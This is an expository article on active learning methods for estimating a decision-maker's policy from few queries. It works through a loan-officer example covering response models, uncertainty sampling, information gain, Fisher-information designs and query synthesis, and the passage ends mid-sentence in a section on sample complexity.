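# Active learning for estimating a decision-maker's behaviour from few queries

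## Estimating a decision-maker from a limited number of questions

Active learning is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, instead of taking them as they come. Researchers use it to estimate how a person or an automated system makes decisions when they can ask about only a few cases. Getting answers uses up money, time or goodwill, and researchers learn almost nothing from many cases, so choosing cases well can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, though it does not always do so.

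Take a loan officer who weighs an applicant's income against the applicant's debt. Her bank would like to predict how she will handle next year's applications, but she has an hour to spare and can look at perhaps twenty cases. Those twenty are the budget. A query is one case that she approves or rejects, or one pair of applicants from which she picks the better. Her decision policy is the rule that turns cases into decisions, and nobody can read it off directly, possibly not even the officer. A simple guess at the policy gives each applicant a utility, a number that is higher for applicants she chooses more often:

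$$u = w_I \times \text{income} - w_D \times \text{debt}$$

with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. The weights are the unknowns. An officer with $w_I = 1$ and $w_D = 2$ needs 20,000 of extra income to make up for 10,000 of extra debt.

### From utilities to choices

The officer will not pick the applicant with the higher utility every time. She gets tired, misreads a figure, or finds two applicants hard to separate. A response model covers this by giving the probability of each answer for any set of utilities. The most common one is the logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry model:

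$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_a - u_b)}}$$

Suppose the officer with weights 1 and 2 must choose between applicant A, who earns 60,000 and owes 20,000, and applicant B, who earns 50,000 and owes 10,000. A's utility is 6 − 4 = 2 and B's is 5 − 2 = 3, so she picks B with probability 0.73. This probability would be 0.88 if B's utility were 2 higher than A's, and 0.5 if the utilities were equal.

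The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an older model in 1927. In it, each look at an option yields the option's utility plus a normally distributed error, and the decision-maker picks whichever total comes out higher:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_a - u_b}{s}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. With $s = 1.7$, the gaps of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.72 and 0.88, so the two models are practically the same on close calls. They differ on easy cases. At a gap of 6, the logistic model predicts a "wrong" answer about once in 400 tries, and Thurstone's about once in 5,000. One careless click on an obvious case therefore distorts an estimate much more if it is based on Thurstone's model.

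Both formulas contain only differences in utility. Comparisons can therefore never reveal its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind training language models on human comparisons. For example, adding 10 to every applicant's utility leaves every probability unchanged. The scale of utility is also ambiguous. Many researchers multiply the difference by a "rationality" parameter $\beta$, which is large for someone whose choices closely follow the utilities. But a careful officer with mild views ($\beta = 2$, weights 1 and 2) answers every query with the same probabilities as a less careful one with strong views ($\beta = 1$, weights 2 and 4). The ratio of the weights is therefore safe to interpret, but their size is safe to interpret only if something else fixes $\beta$.

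### What there is to estimate

Someone who wants to understand the officer tries to estimate the parameters of her policy, which here are the two weights. *The Relative Importance of Financial Statement Items for Lending Decisions* (2005) had this aim. Professional loan officers and students ranked thirty loan portfolios described by six criteria. In the analysis of their rankings, credit history was the most important criterion for both groups, ahead of the financial statement ratios.

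A decision-maker's parameters are harder to estimate than they look. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, pointed out that for positive totals, a judge who computes $X + Y$ and one who computes $\sqrt{X^2 + 2XY + Y^2}$ return identical judgments, so no number of queries could show which formula the judge uses. He also showed that a regression can put a weight of −0.57 on a cue that is uncorrelated with the judgments, because that cue correlates with another one the judge does use. This can happen even if the judge has never seen the first cue. Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgments, which reduces the spurious cue's weight to zero. Real applicants' incomes and debts tend to be correlated, so an analyst who cares about the weights has good reason to invent applicants whose incomes and debts are uncorrelated.

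A second target is predicting future decisions, which is often easier because any two policies that agree on the cases that matter will serve equally well. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, show that the two targets can also differ in computing time. Suppose the officer approves when enough of the boxes she cares about are ticked. Finding out which boxes she counts is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in general. But fitting a score with arbitrary decimal weights is quick, and with enough data the score predicts her decisions as accurately as one likes. The difficulty only matters for long forms, because with a dozen boxes a computer can try all 4,096 combinations. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior*, describe a similar split in work on robots and software agents, where inverse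 reinforcement learning estimates the reward behind someone's behaviour, while imitation learning copies the behaviour directly.

A regulator may want only a single summary figure, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, rather than the weights or individual forecasts. If the officer approves 60% of applicants from one district and 52% from another, the gap is 8 percentage points, and the regulator can get a reasonable estimate of it while knowing almost nothing about how she trades income against debt. Odd, invented applicants are useful for separating two weights, but an approval rate is an average over the people who actually apply, so the analyst needs to use cases that resemble those people or reweight the cases. With several officers, the analyst must also choose whether to estimate each officer's policy or some average of them.

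The aim is to estimate what the officer would decide, not whether the applicant would repay the loan, and the two can differ greatly. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had placed 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic based on their personality-test profiles. He fitted a regression with eleven weights to each psychologist's ratings. The typical regression correlated 0.77 with the ratings of the psychologist it modelled, but only 0.31 with the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and 86% of the regressions beat the psychologist they modelled, apparently because a formula applies the same weights every time. For forecasting the psychologist's ratings, however, the relevant figure is 0.77, and a model that corrects the psychologist's mistakes does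 not forecast them any better for doing so. Regressions fitted to just 86 profiles still beat the psychologists in 72% of comparisons, which is encouraging for small query budgets, although this result also measures agreement with the diagnoses rather than with the psychologists.

Research on nurses and doctors uses the lens model to separate how consistently a clinician applies a policy from how accurate the clinician's judgments are. The model is a pair of matching regressions, one for the clinician's judgments and one for the patients' real outcomes. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* calls this consistency "cognitive control".

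### Asking, and what an answer settles

In passive questioning, the analyst draws cases at random or uses whatever files are at hand. In active questioning, each new query depends on the answers so far. An algorithm can pick the most useful queries from a pool of existing applications, or it can receive applications in a stream and decide, as each one arrives, whether to ask about it or skip it. The analyst can also construct queries. This gives the most freedom, but the constructed cases can be unrealistic. The officer's verdict on an applicant with no income and a million in debt may have little to do with how she decides ordinary applications.

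People find it hard to construct cases that show how they make decisions. In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) had 44 students and university employees choose among four ways of flying around bad weather. After 130 ordinary cases, participants changed one feature of the second-best option in each of 20 more cases until they preferred that option. The edited cases should have marked the boundary between one decision and another. Models trained on 150 ordinary choices matched participants' first choices in 72% of test cases, compared with 59% when the edited cases replaced the last 20 ordinary ones. Part of that gap was probably due to differences between participants, because it shrank to 67% against 64%, which could be chance, when the researchers built both kinds of model for every participant. Participants who made smaller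 edits tended to get better models from the exercise. This correlation is modest (−0.34), but it fits the idea that a constructed case helps when it is close to the boundary.

An answer near the approval boundary can rule out many candidate policies at once. Suppose the officer makes no mistakes and approves whenever income is at least $k$ times debt, where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 8. The version space, the set of candidate policies consistent with all her answers so far, starts with eight members. If she approves an applicant whose income is four times the debt, $k$ must be 4 or less, which rules out half the candidates. Two more well-chosen queries leave one. Asking about a random applicant whose income is twenty times the debt would rule out none of the eight, since all of them would approve.

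A single mistaken answer from the officer permanently removes the true policy from a version space. The usual remedy is a posterior, which gives every candidate policy a probability and updates it after each answer. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's earlier probability by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the analyst starts with two equally likely candidates, a debt-averse officer with weights 1 and 2 and an income-driven officer with weights 2 and 1, and asks about applicants A and B from before. The officer picks A, the higher earner. That answer has a probability of 0.27 under the debt-averse policy and 0.73 under the income-driven one, so the posterior probability of the income-driven policy rises to 0.73. A second answer of the same kind, on a similar pair, raises it to 0.88. The analyst can correct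 for a mistaken answer with another query or two.

### Two ways to be unsure

A forecast of 50% can reflect uncertainty about the officer's response or about her policy. If two applicants have identical incomes and debts, both candidate policies predict a 50% chance that she chooses either one. The uncertainty is all response noise, variation that would remain even if the analyst knew the policy exactly, so her answer would teach the analyst nothing. If instead one applicant has 50,000 more income and 50,000 more debt than the other, the debt-averse policy gives a probability of 0.007 that she chooses the higher earner, and the income-driven policy gives 0.993. The average forecast is again 50%, but now the uncertainty is about which policy she follows, and a single answer nearly settles it. Much of the work in designing selection rules, the formulas that pick the next query, is distinguishing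 these two cases.

Repeating a case is the direct way to measure response noise. Hoffman had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rate the same people again several days later. The first judge's two sets of ratings correlated 0.876, while a linear formula correlated 0.948 with the ratings. A formula can agree with a judge better than the judge does because comparing the formula with the ratings involves one set of random errors, while comparing two sets of ratings involves two. The same happens with choices. At a utility gap of 2, the loan officer repeats her own answer 79% of the time, and someone who knows her utilities predicts it 88% of the time. For the second judge, the repeat correlation was 0.836 and the formula reached only 0.829. After allowing for noise, Hoffman found that the linear formula left about 18% of the variation in this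 judge's ratings unexplained. This is a sign of misspecification, which means that the true policy is outside the class the method can represent, and more queries of the same kind will not fix it.

### Calibration

An estimate of the officer's policy yields probabilities, and people will act on them, so it matters whether they are right as probabilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the cases to which the estimate gives an 80% chance of approval, she should approve about 80%. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, which sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the discrepancies:

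$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert f_b - p_b \rvert$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ forecasts, $p_b$ is their average stated probability and $f_b$ the observed frequency. Suppose an estimate gives 60 applicants a 90% chance and 40 applicants a 60% chance, and the officer approves 48 of the first group and 26 of the second. The discrepancies are 0.10 and 0.05, and the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A low error does not make a forecast useful. She approved 74 of the 100, so a lazy forecaster who had said 74% for everyone would have scored a perfect zero.

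Checking calibration also uses some of the limited number of questions. In the weather experiment, each participant had 20 test cases, which alone gives each person's agreement rate a standard error of about 10 points, nearly as large as the whole 11-point spread between people in the ordinary-training group. Reichman and colleagues warn that active selection can leave a systematically skewed sample, so the analyst cannot simply reuse the answers to active queries and has to keep some randomly drawn cases for the check. Conformal prediction, which replaces probabilities with sets of possible answers, also needs representative cases.

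### Where the problem came from

Three fields arrived at this problem separately. Psychologists of judgment used policy capturing, which fits a regression to a judge's judgments. Hoffman traced the idea to suggestions by Egon Brunswik in 1947 and Kenneth Hammond in 1955. A note in a 1968 journal issue, included in material from the Brunswik Society (2022), credits Joe Ward with using least squares to capture the policy of a single rater. The procedure has changed little. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes presenting respondents with simulated scenarios whose attributes vary, then regressing their evaluations on those attributes. Preference elicitation developed around recommendation and decision-support software, which has to learn what a user likes without asking tiresome or redundant questions. Optimal experimental design comes from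 statistics, where it was developed to get the most precise estimates from a fixed number of measurements.

Policy capturing traditionally required experts to label a fixed set of cases one at a time. In *Active Learning for Capturing Human Decision Policies in a Data Frugal Context*, Grossetête, Marois, Chatelais and colleagues (2022) used active learning to select the cases instead. On three datasets, they compared exploration, which chooses cases from parts of the case space that earlier queries missed, with exploitation, which chooses them using what the current model has learned. Each strategy had trade-offs, and they found benefits in combining the two.

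## How the next question is chosen

To explore or exploit, an algorithm needs a selection rule that scores every available question. The algorithm asks the question with the highest score, updates its estimate with the answer, and scores the remaining questions again. An ideal plan would account for all the answers still to come, but finding one is NP-hard in general, so most rules are greedy, meaning they pick the best single question now.

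The loan officer again has eight possible thresholds $k$ for the ratio of income to debt, all equally likely initially. This time she makes mistakes. On 10% of questions, at random, she gives the opposite of the answer that her threshold implies. In each question, she approves or rejects a loan at a given ratio. At ratio 4, the candidates split evenly, because thresholds 1 to 4 imply approval and 5 to 8 imply rejection. At ratio 1, they split 1 to 7, because only threshold 1 implies approval.

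### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule is to ask about the case whose forecast is closest to 50%:

$$U(x) = 0.5 - \lvert P(\text{approve} \mid x) - 0.5 \rvert$$

At ratio 4 the forecast is 50%, so the score is 0.5. At ratio 1 the chance of approval is 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 7/8 = 0.2, so the score is 0.2.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named this rule uncertainty sampling and used it to sort news headlines by topic. They trained a first classifier on three headlines that belonged to the topic, computed a probability for every unlabelled headline, and obtained labels for the four closest to 0.5, two above and two below, so that exact duplicates could not fill the batch. Then they retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Each round requires one refit and one forecast per case, which is about as little computation as active learning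 can take.

The rule cut the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 500. Much of that saving came because the topics were rare. None covered more than 0.5% of the headlines, so a random sample of a few hundred would have contained almost no examples of a given topic. That part of the saving would be absent for an officer who approves about half her applicants, because a random sample would include many approvals and many refusals.

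Lewis and Gale also conceded that a single fitted classifier understates uncertainty and can give a confident forecast for a kind of case absent from its training data. They describe an alternative, query by committee, which draws two candidates at random from the version space and asks about a case only if they disagree. Two randomly drawn thresholds disagree half the time at ratio 4 and 22% of the time at ratio 1.

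### Halving the version space and removing volume

Generalized binary search works with all the remaining candidates instead of one fitted model. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, writes each candidate $h$ as a function that returns +1 for approval and −1 for rejection, and picks the question with the most even split:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_x \Big\lvert \sum_{h} h(x) \Big\rvert$$

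The sum is 0 at ratio 4 and −6 at ratio 1. The computer has to evaluate every candidate on every distinct question. Here there are eight thresholds and nine questions, since all ratios from 4 up to just under 5 count as the same question. The work grows quickly with more features, because the number of distinct questions for $N$ linear rules over $d$ features grows like $N^d$. There may also be no question that splits the candidates evenly.

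To keep a single mistake from eliminating the true threshold, the analyst can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Three repeats cut the error rate per question from 10% to 2.8%, so nine answers find the threshold with a probability of 92%. Nowak shows that it is more economical to keep every candidate and reweight it after each answer:

$$p_{n+1}(h) \propto p_n(h) \times \begin{cases} 1-\beta & \text{if } h \text{ agrees with the answer} \\ \beta & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

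With $\beta = 0.1$, this is Bayes' rule for the officer. If she approves an applicant at ratio 4, thresholds 1 to 4 each have probability 0.225 and thresholds 5 to 8 each have probability 0.025.

The natural next question is the one that splits this new posterior most evenly. In the example, thresholds 1 and 2 hold 45% of the probability and thresholds 1 to 3 hold 67.5%, so ratio 2 gives the most even split. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) recounts how Horstein used the same idea to send a number over a noisy channel. Each transmitted bit indicated whether the number was above or below the median of the receiver's posterior.

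Volume removal carries halving over to continuous unknowns, such as the weights on income and debt. An answer $y$ shrinks each candidate's probability by the chance that this candidate would have produced $y$. Before rescaling, the total that remains is $P(y \mid x)$, so the answer has removed $1 - P(y \mid x)$. Averaging over the possible answers gives the score:

$$V(x) = 1 - \sum_y P(y \mid x)^2$$

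If the officer made no mistakes, a question at ratio 4 would remove half the candidates, and one at ratio 1 would remove 22% of them on average. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), which estimates what a person wants a robot to do, uses a more cautious version. For each question, it takes the smaller of the volumes that the two answers would remove, then chooses the question for which that volume is largest.

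### Expected information gain

Information gain measures uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely thresholds. A question's expected information gain is the average drop in entropy that its answer will bring. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, call it the most common criterion and typically the best-performing one. With $\theta$ for the unknown policy:

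$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y, x)]\big]$$

The algorithm can compute a question's information gain directly by updating the posterior for each possible answer and measuring the entropy that remains. Either answer at ratio 4 leaves four thresholds with a probability of 0.225 each and four with 0.025 each. That posterior has an entropy of 2.47 bits, down from 3, so the question yields 0.53 bits.

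This takes one posterior update for every combination of question and answer. With 10,000 applications on file and two possible answers, the algorithm would refit the model 20,000 times before asking anything. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by rewriting the same quantity in terms of the answers:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[P(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[P(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]$$

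This form is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. Computing it requires only the current posterior. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part due to response noise. A question scores well if its answer is hard to predict when averaging over the candidate policies but easy to predict given any one of them. For the officer, the noise term is always the entropy of a 10% error rate, 0.47 bits. The question at ratio 4 yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the one at ratio 1 yields 0.72 − 0.47 = 0.25 bits.

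Because of the noise term, the same question yields less information from a respondent who makes more mistakes. If a second officer had the same threshold but made mistakes 30% of the time, the even split would yield only 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of what it yields from the first officer. Liu and colleagues describe rules of this kind that choose both the question and who should answer it.

BALD also works for policies without a fixed formula. Houlsby and colleagues applied it to Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution over whole utility functions. For each pair of options, the posterior gives the utility difference a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, in units where the response noise has variance 1. The score is then approximately

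$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C=\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$. Take two applicants whose estimated utilities are equal, so that $\mu = 0$. If the estimate is exact, the score is zero. It is 0.28 bits at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.67 bits at $\sigma = 3$.

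If an expert can give more than two answers, the sums just have more terms. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same subtraction for experts who give one of three answers about a pair of variables in a causal diagram, averaging over a weighted sample of possible diagrams. Answers on a continuous scale are much harder to handle because the algorithm has to estimate $P(y \mid x)$ by running one simulation inside another. Rainforth and colleagues report that the resulting estimate is biased for any finite number of inner samples and converges slowly. Cutting its mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times the computation, compared with 10 times for ordinary simulation. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses these biased and noisy scores by choosing a probability distribution over questions instead of a single best question.

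### Questions whose answer is a coin flip

Suppose the pool also contains an application whose income page is unreadable, and that the officer approves half of all such files whatever her threshold. Her answer would reveal nothing about the threshold. At the start, the rules score it against the ordinary questions like this:

| Question | Chance of approval | Uncertainty score | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
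|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 4 (splits 4 to 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Ratio 3 (splits 3 to 5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Ratio 2 (splits 2 to 6) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Ratio 1 (splits 1 to 7) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Unreadable file | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the unreadable file joint first with the best question. After one approval at ratio 4, the file ranks first on its own, because its chance of approval is still exactly 50%, while the best ordinary question, now ratio 2, has a 46% chance. Asking about the file leaves the posterior unchanged, so if the pool holds many such files, the algorithm goes through all of them before it asks a question that changes the posterior. Volume removal has the same fault, because with two possible answers its score is $2P(1-P)$, which ranks questions exactly as uncertainty sampling does.

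All three scores rank the ordinary questions the same way, because the noise is the same for each of them and subtracting it doesn't change the order. Houlsby and colleagues note that maximum entropy sampling, which keeps only the first term of the BALD formula, suits regression with constant noise but fails on classification, where noise varies from case to case. An analyst who expects roughly equal noise everywhere therefore loses little by using maximum entropy sampling.

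When the questions are comparisons, any two identical options make a question whose answer is a coin flip. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that such a question attains the maximum volume removal score. In their example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could answer. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck at some other question before it reaches the useless maximum.

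Under information gain, a question with identical options gets the lowest possible score, and the amount of computation is of the same order. Information gain gives higher scores to questions that people can answer confidently, without a separate term for ease. Users in the paper's experiments found these questions easier.

Because information gain is measured in bits, the analyst can also set a penalty in bits for asking a question. Bıyık and colleagues subtract each question's penalty from its expected gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty for trying the officer's patience is 0.25 bits per question, the analyst stops once the best remaining question has 90% of the posterior on one side, because that question would yield only 0.21 bits.

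### Designs based on Fisher information

Classical statistics reaches a similar goal without a posterior. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes as the parameters change, and it governs how precise an estimate can be. For a comparison under the logistic model, Liu and colleagues give it as

$$I(q) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

where $\Delta$ lists the differences between the two options' features and $p$ is the probability that the decision-maker picks the first. The information from separate questions adds up. A D-optimal design picks the set of questions that maximises the logarithm of the determinant of the total, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

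For the officer with weights 1 and 2 on income and debt, a pair of applicants who differ by 10,000 in income alone contributes $p(1-p) = 0.20$ to the income entry of the matrix. Asking about two such pairs doubles that entry but leaves the determinant at zero, because neither pair differs in debt. Replacing one of them with a pair that differs by 10,000 in debt alone raises the determinant to 0.02. The criterion therefore spreads questions over the features. A question with identical options adds nothing to the matrix, because its $\Delta$ is zero.

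The analyst doesn't know $p$ in advance, because it depends on the weights they are trying to find. In the threshold example, suppose the officer's probability of approval rises with the ratio $r$ along a logistic curve centred on her threshold $k$. The information about $k$ is then $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $r = k$. An applicant at ratio 2 is the ideal question if her threshold is 2, but gives 38 times less information if it is 7. Rainforth and colleagues list the usual workarounds: simplify the model, plug in a guess at the parameters, or average over a prior. The first two can produce poor questions, and the third is already close to a Bayesian method. They add that summaries such as the determinant may miss part of what an experiment would reveal.

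Fisher information can also lead to extreme questions. The officer is indifferent between two applicants when one has 20,000 more income and 10,000 more debt than the other. If both differences are ten times as large, she is still indifferent, but the formula gives the question 100 times as much information. That is right if the logistic model holds however far apart the applicants are, but real officers may find such a comparison baffling.

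### Rules that depend on the use of the estimate

D-optimal designs and BALD reduce uncertainty about the whole policy, including parts that no later decision depends on. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a narrower goal, which is to predict the preferred option in every pair. For each pair they compute a confidence interval for the utility difference. If the interval runs from 1 to 5, the first option is already the likely winner, and narrowing the interval would not change the prediction. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 is much narrower but leaves the winner open. G-optimal designs, which minimise the largest prediction variance, would favour the wide interval. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule instead asks about the pair with the largest value of

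$$\text{half-width of the interval} - \lvert \text{estimated difference} \rvert$$

This is −1 for the wide interval and 0.5 for the narrow one. The assumption that no pair is an exact tie matters because a tied pair's interval would keep containing zero, so the rule could keep asking about that pair.

Forecasts usually matter more for some cases than for others. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that BALD can work badly for such problems because it doesn't account for the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. Suppose the bank only wants to know whether the officer's policy is to approve applicants at ratio 7, which it is unless her threshold is 8. The question at ratio 4 yields 0.53 bits about the threshold but only 0.07 about this forecast. The question at ratio 7 yields 0.25 bits about the threshold, all of which is about the forecast. BALD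 therefore ranks the question at ratio 4 higher, even though the question at ratio 7 is more useful to the bank.

A decision-theoretic method scores a question by how much it lowers the expected loss from a later decision. Before any questions, the bank's best guess is that the officer's policy is to approve at ratio 7, and this guess is wrong with probability 1/8. A rejection at ratio 4 would raise that probability to 0.225, still below one half, so the guess would stand whatever she answered and the question has no value. Asking at ratio 7 lowers the expected error from 12.5% to 10%. But if wrongly predicting approval costs the bank five times as much as wrongly predicting rejection, the bank should change its guess once the chance that her threshold is 8 exceeds 1/6. A rejection at ratio 4 would then change the guess, so asking there lowers the expected loss from 0.63 to 0.45. Asking at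 ratio 7 is still better, because it lowers the expected loss to 0.15.

Houlsby and colleagues accept that performance on the final task is usually the ultimate goal, but object that calculating it for every possible question takes a lot of computation and that the analyst may not know the losses or the future cases in advance. In robotics, a version of this approach aims to find the best behaviour without learning all the person's preferences. *APReL* (2021), a software library that also implements volume removal and information gain, includes a rule that compares behaviours suited to two candidate sets of weights. The rule picks the comparison where acting on the wrong candidate would cause the most regret, meaning the loss relative to the best behaviour.

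### Diversity and batches

An analyst may have to send officers several questions at once, and the highest-scoring questions can be near-copies of each other. Two applicants at ratio 4 yield 0.53 bits each alone but only 0.74 together, while applicants at ratios 3 and 5 yield 0.50 each alone and 0.90 together. Choosing the second question after seeing the first answer would yield 1.06 bits, so even a well-chosen batch provides less information than asking one question at a time.

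Computing the joint information of every possible batch quickly becomes infeasible, so most batch methods add a measure of variety among the questions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* compares several batch methods. Greedy selection takes the questions with the highest scores. The medoid methods group high-scoring questions into clusters and select the most central question from each. Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the lower-scoring one.

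El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, multiply uncertainty by diversity. Their task is to tune a controller, the program that steers a machine, from a person's comparisons of its movements:

$$a(x) = U(x) \times \big(\text{distance to the nearest pair already asked} + \text{distance between the two options}\big)$$

The second distance deals with the coin-flip problem. Two nearly identical movements always have a forecast near 50%, and the method generally did poorly without this term. The formula takes less computation than information gain, but it only partly fixes the problem. Two very different options can still be a coin flip under every candidate policy, like the unreadable loan file, and the formula then gives them a high score.

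### Constructing the question

Query synthesis computes the best question and builds it, whereas the methods described so far choose from a list. For a linear rule with two weights, only the direction of the weights matters, and each direction is a point on a circle. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) describes how a constructed question cuts this circle in half. The first answer leaves a half-circle of possible directions, and the second, if correct, leaves a quarter-circle.

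A question composed by an algorithm has to make sense to the person answering it. Lewis and Gale chose among existing texts because a text composed by their algorithm would probably have meant nothing to a reader. El Hasnaouy and colleagues construct questions that people can understand. They pick a new starting position for the machine, run the current best controller and a randomly chosen one from there, and ask which movement is better.

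Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build the person's limits into the response model. They place each option at a point in space, place the decision-maker's ideal at an unknown point $w$, and assume that she prefers the closer option. With the usual constant noise, this model favours comparisons between options that are far apart. Their version makes the noise in judging an option grow with its squared distance from the ideal:

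$$P(p \text{ over } q) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4 + \lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is any symmetric curve that turns a score into a probability, such as the logistic one, and $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the officer's ideal loan is 210,000, the analyst's best guess is 200,000, and $\sigma_0$ is 0.5 with the logistic curve. If the officer is offered loans of 199,000 and 201,000, she has a 63% chance of picking the one closer to her ideal. With 190,000 and 210,000, the chance rises to 88%. With 100,000 and 300,000, it falls back to 63%, because both are so far from her ideal that she struggles to compare them.

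Info-Synth uses BALD's two terms to construct the best pair directly. It makes the answer as uncertain as possible by centring the pair on the current estimate of the ideal point, and keeps the noise low by placing the two options along the direction in which the posterior is most spread out. A one-dimensional search then finds the best distance between them. The amount of computation grows with the number of posterior samples times the square of the number of dimensions, and does not depend on pool size. Scoring every pair in a pool is far slower, because 500 items already make 124,750 pairs.

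If the analyst can use only existing items, replacing each option in the ideal pair with the nearest existing item may produce a pair with quite different geometry. Nadagouda and colleagues instead filter whole pairs. In low dimensions, they keep the pairs that should lose the least information compared with the ideal pair, based on how steeply information falls off around it. In high dimensions, they keep pairs with roughly the right midpoint and separation. They then compute the exact information gain for only the remaining pairs.

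In simulations with four-dimensional options, Info-Synth estimated the ideal point more accurately than random questions did. It also beat an earlier synthesis method at the higher of two noise levels, but the two performed almost equally at the lower one. This second comparison is a little unfair, as the paper acknowledges, because the earlier method assumes a different response model. On a dataset of text summaries, the filtered version predicted one user's preferences about as well as a search of the full pool and chose its questions much faster. The gain in speed is convincing, but simulated users that follow the model cannot show whether people's answers really become less reliable at both extremes.

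### What the rules assume

Every score in this section depends on a response model. If the officer makes mistakes 30% of the time and the analyst assumes 10%, then after one approval at ratio 4 the analyst gives thresholds 1 to 4 a combined probability of 90% instead of the correct 70%. Later questions then concentrate on that half of the range too early. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that how well information gain works depends on how closely the model matches reality, and that simple heuristics can do better when no accurate model is available.

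The rules also assume that the policy stays fixed during questioning. If the officer's threshold drifts from 3 to 5 during the hour, the algorithm will treat her new answers as mistakes. The questions themselves may change her policy. In *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) had 326 people choose repeatedly among three options with unknown chances of a reward. Some participants faced chances selected for information gain, including options that always or never gave a reward. The others faced more ordinary chances. A model in which people tend to repeat or avoid their last choice best described 45% of the first group but only 14% of the second. The researchers suggest that participants may have adapted their strategies to the rewards they faced, a possibility that none of the models allowed for. They also warn that people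 may behave differently if they notice that an experiment reacts to their answers, and that a wrong model may do the most harm when each question depends on earlier answers.

Finally, the analyst has to decide what the estimate is for, because no selection rule can determine that. Valentin and colleagues give the example of choosing a survey question about political views when most people are moderate. A moderate question is likely to be the most informative for placing a random respondent on the scale, while a polarising one is better for separating extremists from everyone else.

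## What theory says about the number of questions needed

Choosing questions well reduces how many are needed, and this reduction is easiest to calculate when only one number is unknown. Suppose the officer approves every applicant whose chance of repaying the loan is at least some threshold between 0 and 1. The analyst knows each applicant's chance and wants to find the threshold to within 0.01.

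If the officer makes no mistakes, the analyst can halve the remaining range with each question by asking about an applicant in the middle of it. After $n$ questions the range has a width of $2^{-n}$, so a precision of $\epsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ questions, rounded up. For example, a precision of 0.01 takes 7 questions.

Random applicants are much less efficient, because in the end only two answers matter: those for the weakest applicant she approved and the strongest she rejected. If applicants' chances are uniform between 0 and 1, $n$ of them leave an average gap of about $2/n$ around the threshold, so shrinking it to 0.01 takes about 200. A guarantee takes more. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that any threshold consistent with the answers is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, with probability $1-\delta$, after

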